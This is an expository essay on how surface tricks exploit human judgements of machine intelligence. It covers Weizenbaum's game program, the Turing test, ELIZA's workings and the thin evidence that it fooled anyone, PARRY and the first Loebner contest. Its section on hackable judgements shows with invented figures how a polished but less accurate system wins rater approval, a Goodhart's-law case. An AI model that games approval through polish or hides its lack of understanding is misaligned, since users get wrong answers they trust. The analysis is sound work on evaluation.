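# How superficial tricks can exploit human judgements of machine intelligence

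## When is a judgement of machine intelligence hackable?

People who judge how clever, human or competent a computer program is rarely look inside it. They judge it by its output, such as the text it types or the moves it makes. Some features of the output sway them but are irrelevant to what they are judging, so a maker who knows those features can get a better verdict without building a better program. *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (Weizenbaum, 1962), published in the trade magazine Datamation, described an early case. Joseph Weizenbaum, who then worked at General Electric's computer laboratory and later wrote the chatbot ELIZA, had devised a strategy for five-in-a-row, a two-player relative of noughts and crosses played on a 19 by 19 board. His colleague R. C. Shepardson turned it into a working program.

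The strategy is simple. A chain is any five consecutive squares in a line. A chain that holds none of the opponent's marks can still become a winning row, and the program gives it a weight that depends on how many of the player's own marks it holds: 5 for one mark, 25 for two, 80 for three and 1,000 for four. For each candidate square the program adds up the weights of the live chains that run through it, once from the machine's side (M) and once from the human player's side (P). It then computes

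N = K₁P + R·K₂M

where K₁ and K₂ are small fixed whole numbers and R is the highest M on the board divided by the highest P. The machine marks the square with the largest N, and a random number settles ties. Because R changes from move to move, the play drifts between attack and defence. For a while the machine lets its opponent build up a position, and only now and then does it turn obviously defensive. Weizenbaum wrote that this helped to create "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

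The program generally beat novices, even when it moved second, and Weizenbaum admitted that he had never beaten it. Printouts of the games showed that novices often chose the same square the program would have chosen. After many games, a novice would suddenly start to play in an entirely different way, and from then on he won rather regularly.

Weizenbaum opened the article with a gibe at his own field. Anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program, he wrote, sets out to fool some observers for some time, and one can measure their success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on. A program that fools 80 per cent of its audience for five minutes therefore scores the same as one that fools 20 per cent for twenty minutes. He hardly meant this as a serious yardstick, since he added that programs so complex or badly documented that their own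 programmers lose track of them must have the highest IQs. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, a history of Weizenbaum's early work, calls the passage a "caustic screed" and concludes that Weizenbaum cared less about the algorithm than about how people interpreted it. The formula is still useful because it shows a way of measuring success that ignores how well the program plays.

### Three questions that judges answer

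Whether the moves of Weizenbaum's program misled an observer depends on what the observer was trying to judge. The program won, so an observer could correctly call it a strong opponent for a beginner, but anyone who called it spontaneous after watching the same moves was wrong, because it was adding up weights.

Researchers have mostly asked judges one of three questions. "Is it human?" has a definite answer, which the experimenter knows, so anyone can count the mistakes. "Is it intelligent?" has no established answer to check judgements against, and Weizenbaum called trying to define intelligence a sterile activity, at least for the time being. "Is this answer good?" falls between the two. It can be settled for a sum, but advice may be good in some respects and poor in others, and reasonable people will rank two essays differently.

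The same feature of a reply can support one judgement and count against another. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which proposed what people now call the Turing test, includes a specimen dialogue in which the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about thirty seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The answer is slow and wrong, but it is fairly good evidence that a person is typing. Turing remarks elsewhere in the paper that a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

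### Surface features, random mistakes and exploitable biases

A surface feature is a property of the output, such as length, typos, tone or formatting, that can change without changing the quality being judged. Whether a property counts as a surface feature therefore depends on the question. Typos are a surface feature when the question is whether a medical answer is correct, but not when the question is whether somebody has proofread it.

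What counts as superficial when a judge asks "Is it human?" depends on the judge's purpose. Someone who wants to keep bots off a dating site only needs to know whether a user is human. Nothing a machine writes can make it human, so for this purpose everything in its output is superficial, including real knowledge and wit. For someone who uses the same test as evidence of intelligence, a better grasp of the conversation is substantive, but dropping a few capital letters is still superficial.

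A judgement is hackable when a system's maker can reliably improve its result by changing surface features alone. Many bad judgements are not hackable. Suppose that each of 25 judges, working independently, picks the better of two systems 70 per cent of the time. Individual judges will often be wrong, but the majority will pick the better system about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that the worse system has tidier formatting, which sways the judges so that each picks the better system only 40 per cent of the time. The majority will then pick the worse system about 85 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would do so even more often, because adding judges averages out random errors but not a shared bias.

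A machine's maker can exploit a bias only if some feature of the machine shifts verdicts in a known direction, for most judges, most of the time. An interrogator who calls everyone a machine is badly biased, but the maker can't exploit that bias because no change of spelling or tone will alter the verdict.

An experimenter can test whether a judgement is hackable by varying the surface while holding the target quality fixed. For example, they might write one answer in two versions with the same claims and the same errors, one as a plain paragraph and the other with headings and a confident tone, and then show each version to a random half of the judges. If the second version scores higher, the formatting and tone raised its score. The same design works for the other two questions. A chatbot can make typos with one group of people and none with another. The five-in-a-row program could wait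 a few seconds before some of its moves, which wouldn't change how well it plays. If more observers then called it intelligent, the pauses would be the reason.

In practice, it is hard to change a surface feature while keeping quality fixed. Longer answers usually contain more information, so people may have good reason to prefer them. Padding an answer with repetition adds length without adding information, but real systems might never pad their answers this way. Comparing two finished products cannot show whether judges are responding to quality or surface features, because the products differ in both. A feature that has no effect on one group of judges may still influence another.

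A companion test keeps the surface fixed and varies the quality, which shows whether the judges notice quality at all. A judgement can do well on this test and still be hackable, because people can respond to both quality and surface.

### Turing's test and the observer's state of mind

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with something definite. He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in a separate room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and the usual modern version sets a machine against a human. Turing's word for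 each of the two is "witness". This is a three-party test because the interrogator compares two witnesses. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human.

The design already removes some surface features. Turing wanted typed answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator, and he kept the witnesses out of sight and out of reach. He saw little point in making a thinking machine "more human" by dressing it in artificial flesh. But typed text still has surface features, including pace, as the thirty-second pause shows, and manner. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness in the specimen dialogue replies "Count me out on this one" and says that it never could write poetry. The reply sounds very human, but any program could print it, even one with no information about sonnets.

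Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Blind guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The machine he expected by about 2000 would therefore pass for the human in at least 30 per cent of games (its win rate, in later experiments), and interrogators might still identify it correctly more often than not. He did not propose the figure as the mark at which a machine counts as thinking.

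Turing specified an average interrogator, and Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, points out that he later repeated the condition, saying that the judges should "not be expert about machines". Gonçalves offers two explanations. The first is that Turing wanted the test to register a change in how ordinary people regard machines. The second is that he thought experts were biased too, in the opposite direction from the public. The evidence for the second comes from Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, which contains a chess-playing experiment that *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* treats as the first version of his test.

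In that report Turing said that how far we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in it. Two people can therefore disagree about the same object because one of them knows the rules it follows. Weizenbaum credited Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with the similar idea that an activity looks intelligent to observers who cannot see how it produces its results, and that once they do see, they often feel a little fooled and call it "merely mechanical".

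Whether a judgement is hackable therefore depends on who is judging. A verdict can also change because the observer has learned something, even if the program and its output stay the same. Two well-known tendencies push judgements of intelligence in opposite directions. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has because its output resembles human talk. It is named after Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which played a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements back into questions. The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, describes something very close to this, in which an observer who has heard the program explained thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

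Gonçalves calls the AI effect the conceptual dual of the ELIZA effect, since the ELIZA effect leads people to overrate a machine's intelligence and the AI effect leads them to underrate it. The two errors do not cancel out, because they tend to affect different people, or the same person before and after an explanation. Replacing lay judges with experts may only replace one error with the other. Not every change of mind is an error, however. Someone who learns how the five-in-a-row program works is right to stop calling it spontaneous, but would be wrong to conclude that it plays badly.

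### Two invented systems and Goodhart's law

A surface feature such as polished writing can badly mislead even fairly competent judges. In an invented example, two systems answer factual questions, and human raters approve or reject each answer. System A writes plainly and is right 80 per cent of the time, while System B writes with polish but is right 70 per cent of the time. The raters are better at recognising correct answers than errors, and polish makes errors harder to spot.

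| Invented figures | Plain system A | Polished system B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 70% |
| Approval of right answers | 90% | 95% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 30% | 60% |
| Overall approval | 78% | 84.5% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 21.3% |

A's score is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78, and B's is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845, so B scores 6.5 points higher despite being less accurate. The raters do better than guessing, since they approve right answers more often than wrong ones for both systems. But a user who relies on their approval will get a wrong answer about once in 13 times with A and more than once in five with B.

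The test for hackability separates the two causes. If B kept its accuracy of 70 per cent but lost its polish, and the raters treated its answers as they treat A's, its score would fall to 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72, six points below A's. Polish therefore added 12.5 points to B's score, 9 of them from wrong answers that the raters would otherwise have rejected. A plain system would have to be right about 91 per cent of the time to match B's score, while a polished system could narrowly beat A by being right only 52 per cent of the time.

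Approval is a good measure as long as every system in the comparison writes plainly, because the more accurate system then always scores higher. It stops being a good measure when makers start to work on the score itself and discover that polish raises it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Weizenbaum's formula is an extreme version, since it rewards only fooling people.

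B could have been developed without any intent to deceive. A team that tries several versions and keeps the one raters approve most often will end up with the polished one, because with these numbers, ten extra points of accuracy would raise a plain system's score by only six points. Once the system is polished, the team has even less incentive to improve accuracy, since the same ten-point gain would raise its score by only three and a half points.

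## How did ELIZA work, and how good is the evidence that it fooled people?

Weizenbaum's five-in-a-row program played well, but ELIZA, the conversation program he wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966, had no comparable skill. It made most of its replies by rearranging the user's own words. Its reputation for having fooled people rests mainly on one sentence in a paper, two anecdotes and a transcript that Weizenbaum tidied up. The better-known anecdote is about a woman who knew she was typing to a machine.

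ELIZA ran on an IBM mainframe that many people shared. The user typed a sentence or two on a connected typewriter, then pressed the carriage return twice to get a reply. Users had to avoid question marks, because the system treated them as an instruction to delete the line. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because users could keep teaching it to speak better. The program only matches and rearranges text. The words it looks for and the phrases it uses in replies are in a separate file that anyone could edit or replace, called the script. Scripts in Welsh and German existed by 1966. The famous DOCTOR script imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to keep talking and gave them little direction.

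### From a typed sentence to a reply

*ELIZA*, the 1966 paper, explains the procedure in enough detail for other programmers to copy it. The program reads the user's message from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50. As it reads, the program also swaps first and second person, so that "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it discards the rest of the message if it has already found a keyword. Otherwise, it discards everything up to that point and carries on. It therefore transforms only one phrase or sentence, however much the user types.

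A sentence often contains several keywords, so the script gives each one a rank. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". If the program chose "I" because it came first, the reply might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you." Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who say "everybody", "nobody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. The program can then print "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds far more perceptive but relies on an insight that Weizenbaum had already written into the script.

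Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are templates for splitting a sentence. Each of these rules has its own reassembly rules, which build a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and, wanting to seem sympathetic, asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

His worked example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me" and the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME). The 0 stands for any number of words, so the rule fits any sentence that ends in "me" and has "you" somewhere before it. It cuts this one into four parts:

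| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Sentence | It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program prints the words in the rule and replaces the number with part 3 of the user's sentence, "hate", which gives "What makes you think I hate you". It discards "It seems that". The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means, so a user who typed "It seems that you glorp me" would get "What makes you think I glorp you".

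If a rule doesn't fit, the program tries the next one on the list. The rule (0 YOU 1 ME) requires exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it fits the sentence above but not "It seems you hate and love me". A sensible script writer therefore ends the list with a catch-all such as (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence that contains the keyword. A rule can also make the program drop the keyword and try another from the same sentence.

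Weizenbaum simplified this example a little. The running program swaps the pronouns before it applies the rules, so the rules for the keyword "you" match "I". When a user types "You are very helpful", the program changes it to the ungrammatical "I are very helpful", matches that to the pattern (0 I ARE 0) and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The program also records which reassembly rule it used last. The next time the same decomposition rule applies, it uses the next reassembly rule on the list, returning to the start after the last one. A user who types "Am I sick" may get "Do you believe you are sick" one time and "Why do you ask" another time. If the reply were always the same, users would soon notice that it was mechanical. Cycling through the rules avoids this without adding any understanding.

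When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA's simplest fallback is a remark with no content, such as "Please go on" or "I see". The cleverer fallback reuses something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program turns that sentence into an extra reply, such as one beginning "Earlier you said your", and puts it in a queue. If it later finds no keyword and an internal counter is in the right state, it prints the oldest reply in the queue.

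The transcript in the 1966 paper ends with one of these. Early on, a woman tells the program that her boyfriend made her come here. Twelve remarks later, when it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, she types "Bullies." The program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. It asked this because it had found no keyword in "Bullies" and the remark about the boyfriend was at the front of the queue. A therapist who asked the same question would be hinting that the boyfriend is a bully too.

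### Why Weizenbaum chose a therapist

Weizenbaum explained that a psychiatric interview is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that the reply has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The same reply from a friend or a travel agent would be very odd.

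Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, whether or not it is true. The speaker then credits the listener with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. The role therefore hid the program's lack of knowledge, and Weizenbaum didn't have to store facts about boats or anything else. He later made the same point in an interview with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, which Shrager quotes. He told her that people at cocktail parties often keep a conversation going without really understanding what the other person has said, and that he didn't consider this cheating.

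ELIZA also performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, because they then started with helpful assumptions. Weizenbaum thought users could excuse a strange reply, and might even think more highly of their conversation partner for it, but that too many excuses, or contradictory ones, could make them abandon their whole idea of the partner.

Weizenbaum acknowledged in *ELIZA* that one of the program's main objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding". A useful successor would instead have to show the user where it had misunderstood, so that the user could correct it. He also proposed a harder test than keeping a conversation going: whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what it had been told. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded almost everything the user typed. If a man said that he was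 unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program would not detect the contradiction.

The therapist role is almost purely a surface feature, because changing the script changes who the user seems to be talking to without changing the underlying program. But Weizenbaum pointed out that a script also contains some hypotheses about the world, such as the one about people who say "everybody". To measure how much the role itself contributed, researchers would have to give similar users the same underlying program in a different role. Weizenbaum suggested experiments of this general kind, including one that would make the program worse step by step until people stopped believing in it, but the paper reports no results from any of them.

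### Who was fooled, and who knew?

The only evidence in Weizenbaum's paper that ELIZA passed for human is one sentence saying that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that it was not. He called this a striking form of Turing's test and immediately asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He did not report how many subjects there were, what they had been told beforehand, or how long it took to convince them. He also did not give the numbers needed for his half-serious formula of 1962.

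The best-known story is about Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), a blog post for the Eliza Archaeology project, David M. Berry traces it back at least to *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), the sequel to the ELIZA paper. She had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time and one day asked to talk to it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He retold the story in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, writing that she had watched him for many months and therefore "surely knew" it was merely a program.

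So the program did not fool her about what it was. She may still have believed that it understood her, but we can't tell, because Weizenbaum did not report what she typed after he left or what she thought of the replies. Her employer had been watching her type about herself, and many people would have wanted him to leave even if they had been writing in a diary. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) suggests that ELIZA may also have appealed to people partly because they knew it was a machine and could therefore talk to it in private. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that some users were just having fun.

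Later versions of the story blur these details. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes the secretary's request and then concludes that simulated intelligence was enough to fool people. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* treats her and the woman in the published transcript as one person, who looks over her shoulder mid-conversation and asks Weizenbaum to leave. They may have been the same person. A man who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told the Eliza Archaeology project that they were, but Berry could not confirm this or name either of them.

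The transcript is not a reliable record of anyone's conversation. Berry compared the printed versions with one dated 22 March 1965 in the MIT archives. In the archive version, the patient hopes to get along with her father and her mother is never mentioned, while in the 1966 paper she hopes to get along with her mother. Her early line "He's right. I am unhappy" also becomes "It's true. I am unhappy". Berry thinks Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. The published text is still good evidence of the kind of reply the program could produce, but not of how any one user responded to ELIZA.

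In the other anecdote, somebody did believe he was dealing with a human. Daniel Bobrow, who headed AI research at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting company near MIT, tells it in *A Turing Test Passed*. At about nine one Saturday morning, a BBN vice-president came to the computer room hoping to use the machine for a demonstration. He found a note on the teletype with instructions to type all messages into it and end them with a period. A version of ELIZA was running, and he took it for Bobrow.

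The introduction to Bobrow's story calls it one of the first times a computer was known to have passed Turing's test. That is generous, because the vice-president, unlike Turing's interrogator, had no reason to suspect a machine. He just wanted some computer time, and the note on the teletype would have encouraged him to think that somebody was reading his messages. The episode does show that a program as simple as ELIZA could get through an exchange without making a user doubt his assumption that he was talking to a person. It also shows that the therapist role wasn't essential, since the vice-president thought he was talking to a colleague.

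The two anecdotes therefore support different claims. The vice-president thought a person was typing, while the secretary knew it was a program and may or may not have been wrong about anything else. Only his mistake would count in the machine's favour in a Turing test. Her behaviour is closer to what later worried Weizenbaum, because telling her that ELIZA was a program would have made no difference.

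### What Garfinkel saw in ELIZA

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had an explanation for such behaviour before he used ELIZA. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to make sense of one another, and Eisenmann and colleagues have reconstructed his unpublished work on conversation programs from his archive. In the late 1950s he invited people to try what he described as an alternative form of psychotherapy. They asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem through a microphone, and reflected on each answer with the microphone off. The counsellor's answers were random, but people took them as answers to their questions. When an answer puzzled them, they searched for what the counsellor must have had in mind, sometimes by asking another question. This effort typically left them more satisfied with the conversation.

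The experiment isolates the listener's contribution. It doesn't test whether a machine can pass for a human, because the participants believed, correctly, that a human was answering them. A random "yes" or "no" carries no information about the question, whereas ELIZA's replies at least contain the user's own words. If people can get a meaningful consultation from random answers, they don't need much from DOCTOR to find its replies meaningful.

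Garfinkel spent 1967–68 at Harvard, where he discussed ELIZA with Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, who were using it for psychiatric research. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he argued that the program supplies only half of each exchange, and that nobody can understand what it is doing "until you get the other violinist". The user has to treat each line as a response to the one before and decide what to type next, and that decision settles what the earlier lines meant. People normally do this for each other, assuming that a partner is competent until the partner shows otherwise and expecting the same in return. ELIZA couldn't do the same for the user, so the user did extra work, which Garfinkel thought made users more invested in the conversation and more satisfied with it.

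In 1969, back at UCLA, Garfinkel and his student William Korn ran scripts much like DOCTOR on a teaching program called LYRIC. They tried to make the conversations go wrong, because Garfinkel believed that breakdowns expose rules people normally follow without noticing. His archive holds fifteen of these runs. In one, he typed little except "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots. The program replied "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY", asked him to tell it more, and finally printed that its opinion wasn't important, followed by "MACHINE DOWN". In another, Korn typed in the words of a Beatles song. Korn also wrote scripts with randomised replies, so that nobody could predict them. The runs seem to have stopped when Garfinkel failed to get a grant.

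None of this evidence gives a count of the people ELIZA fooled. In the LYRIC runs, two investigators who knew how the program worked were trying to break it. Garfinkel offered an explanation and, in a note on one of the printouts, distinguished reading a finished transcript from going through the conversation for the first time. A reader can see at a glance that "I understand perfectly" is an absurd reply to "Well", but the person at the keyboard has to type something next without yet knowing whether the conversation will come to make sense. Judges who read transcripts and judges who hold the conversations themselves might therefore reach different verdicts on the same program.

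Eisenmann and colleagues use this work to challenge the common view that ELIZA's users were deluded. They argue that the user and the program produced the meaning of the conversation together, and that this meaning was real to the user. They deliberately take no position on whether ELIZA was intelligent. Their account describes fairly what users did and explains how sensible people could enjoy talking to such a simple program. But a conversation can be meaningful to the person having it even if the program understands none of it, and anyone judging the program needs to distinguish the two. Because people's readiness to make sense of a partner's words is normal and useful, a program's maker can rely on it.

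### A research tool that became a chatbot

Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer prints, and never meant to build a chatbot. The full title of the 1966 paper describes a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and the paper proposes experiments in which subjects would believe that a human in another room was typing the replies. Shrager also cites an outline, signed by Weizenbaum and recently found in the MIT archives, for a companion paper that never appeared. The outline begins by observing that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

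Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. McGuire, Lorch and Quarton came closest to doing so, at a psychiatric laboratory of the Massachusetts General Hospital. ELIZA suited them because it held one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other. They noted that its plausible conversation often led to disputes over the computer's intelligence, which they regarded as a distraction from their work.

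Meanwhile, copies of the program spread. Soon after the paper came out, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at BBN, wrote his own version from Weizenbaum's description to learn the language Lisp. BBN was a founding site of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's version spread over the network to other AI laboratories. Weizenbaum's original, written in a language few others used, did not. In 1977, the year the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 went on sale, the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a version in BASIC that was only a couple of pages long. Hobbyists typed it in and wrote hundreds of variants. Through these copies, the public got DOCTOR without the research programme behind it. The original code was lost until researchers rediscovered it in 2021.

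Shrager presents this as a hypothesis, and McCorduck's account is some evidence against it. She interviewed Weizenbaum and wrote that he intended ELIZA to simulate or caricature a conversation between a Rogerian therapist and a patient. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher who wants to study an illusion has to create it first, and Weizenbaum's 1966 paper leaves little doubt that he had experiments in mind. Shrager also claims that ELIZA is "only barely a chatbot", but this seems to be mostly about the word, because people did chat with ELIZA and Weizenbaum published a sample of the chat.

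The vice-president in Bobrow's story probably mistook Cosell's copy of ELIZA for a colleague, since Cosell wrote his version on BBN's PDP-1 computer and the vice-president was sitting at that computer's teletype. Weizenbaum did not create the setting that made the program convincing.

### Who named the ELIZA effect?

IEEE Spectrum credits the name "ELIZA effect" to Weizenbaum. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* credits it to Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, but the definition it attributes to her is by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Other writers cite Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995) for the name.

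None of these attributions is secure, and it remains unknown who used the name first. Weizenbaum described the phenomenon in 1976, but the Eliza Archaeology project treats the name as a later coinage. Hofstadter's book can't be the origin, because the term was appearing in online forums by 1991. He didn't claim to have invented it. He wrote that "mountains of prose" already existed on the Eliza effect, and the works he pointed to date from 1976 and 1977. Turkle's definition comes from *Life on the Screen*, which is also a book of the 1990s.

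Most people now quote Hofstadter's or Turkle's definition of the ELIZA effect, and the two differ slightly. Hofstadter defines it as people reading far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols that a computer has put together. Turkle defines it as a more general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are, and she adds that very small amounts of interactivity make people project their own complexity onto the program. A person's behaviour may be enough evidence of the effect Turkle describes, so the secretary's request for privacy perhaps qualifies. But we can't tell whether the request fits Hofstadter's definition without knowing what the secretary read into the replies.

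### Weizenbaum's conclusions in 1976

In 1966, Weizenbaum wrote in *ELIZA* that people increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever interprets that output has to judge how far to believe it, just as ELIZA's user does. He already saw "a certain danger" in how easily the program had shown a computer could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps also of trustworthy judgement.

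Weizenbaum's unease led him to attack the ambitions of his own field in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on the book, lists three reactions to ELIZA that had shocked him: people wanted to talk to it in private, therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand natural language.

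Weizenbaum wrote that users quickly became emotionally involved with the program and treated it unmistakably as a person. He said he had not realised that such short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His published evidence hardly supports the word "delusional", since the example he gave was his secretary, who by his own account held no false belief about what ELIZA was. Shrager, like Eisenmann and colleagues, rejects the idea that users were making some abnormal error, and argues that they were interpreting words as people do all the time. Weizenbaum does seem to be right that knowing ELIZA was a program did not stop people from confiding in it.

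Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had collaborated with Weizenbaum, wanted to use conversation programs to treat actual patients, an idea Weizenbaum found dehumanising. The belief that ELIZA had solved language understanding also contradicted what Weizenbaum had been writing for years. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, he had argued that no listener, human or machine, understands anything absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. ELIZA understood enough to keep a patient talking, but a therapist has to understand much more to work out what is wrong with the patient.

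The book contains little about ELIZA itself, as Shrager points out. Its main conclusion is that giving some tasks to computers is morally wrong even if computers can do them, and Weizenbaum counted psychotherapy among these tasks. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone having mistaken ELIZA for a person. Weizenbaum would have objected to replacing a therapist with the program even if the patient knew exactly how it worked and felt better after using it.

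## Which tricks fooled judges before large language models?

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wanted to treat patients by computer, also built PARRY, a Stanford University program that imitated a man with paranoia. Such a patient may dodge questions, change the subject or take offence for no reason. A program that can't follow the conversation may do the same, so PARRY's failures could pass for symptoms. Judges who read its interviews did no better than chance at telling it from a real patient. For the next forty years, chatbot makers kept using odd characters to excuse odd replies.

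### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* that it searched each sentence for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It tracked three variables called anger, fear and mistrust. Humiliating or controlling remarks raised anger, physical threats raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly and neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a reply from prewritten lists based on the topic and the three variables. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its topic or started a new one.

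Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Franklin Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a program, and asked which one. Forty-one replied, and 21 (51 per cent) were right. They also asked 100 computer scientists, of whom 67 replied and 32 (48 per cent) were right. The figures on the website History of Information, 33 psychiatrists who were right 48 per cent of the time, don't match Colby's own reports.

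In one transcript, the doctor asks PARRY, the patient, why people stare at him, and PARRY replies "What about my looks?" When the doctor asks how he likes the hospital, PARRY says that he doesn't communicate very much with others. Both replies sound like a suspicious man avoiding the question.

The result is weaker than it sounds. With only 41 replies, the psychiatrists' true success rate could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. The judges also could not ask their own questions, and the interviewers had no reason to ask questions that might expose a program. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

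*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a follow-up experiment with a version of PARRY that printed its stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Of the 69 psychiatrists who judged its transcripts against a patient's, 34 were right, again no better than chance. The judges did just as badly when the replies had nothing to do with the questions, so the original result can't show that PARRY's simulation of fear and anger was convincing.

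Yet psychiatrists did notice a difference when Colby and Hilf asked them to rate the replies. For bizarreness, they gave the random version an average of 4.89 and the real patients 2.38. They also rated the ordinary PARRY higher than patients for failing to understand language, and lower for delusions. Presumably the judges could see that some replies were stranger than others but couldn't tell whether the strange ones came from a machine or a very ill man.

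Some invented figures illustrate how much a persona can help a program fool judges, even if the program itself is no better. Suppose an ordinary person gives a baffling reply once in 50 times and a poor program once in four. A baffling reply is then 12.5 times as likely to come from the program, and a judge who began undecided should be about 93 per cent sure that it did. If the human is instead a disturbed patient who gives baffling replies once in five times, the same reply is only 1.25 times as likely to come from the program, and the judge should be only about 56 per cent sure.

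In 1974, Weizenbaum replied to the PARRY test with a spoof announcement of a program that simulated an autistic child by not responding at all. He added that it could run on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but its logic is sound. If a condition involves unresponsiveness, a machine can match it by doing nothing, and that match does not help explain the condition. Colby and Hilf had already conceded part of this in 1973, when they wrote that a model's builder learned very little from asking judges which patient was the machine, and that ratings on separate dimensions were more useful.

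### The first Loebner Prize contest

The next well-known test was a public competition. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller prize each year for the most human-like entry. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, and Weizenbaum was a member.

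*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives the fullest account of the day. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was one of the referees. The judges were ten members of the public without special knowledge of computer science, recruited through a newspaper advertisement. They talked to six programs and two humans. The organisers had planned for four humans, but some of the rented computers failed, and the delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

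The committee knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so it limited each terminal to a single topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare, and required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Both humans ranked above all six programs on average. The top program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, won $1,500, and five of the ten judges classified it as human.

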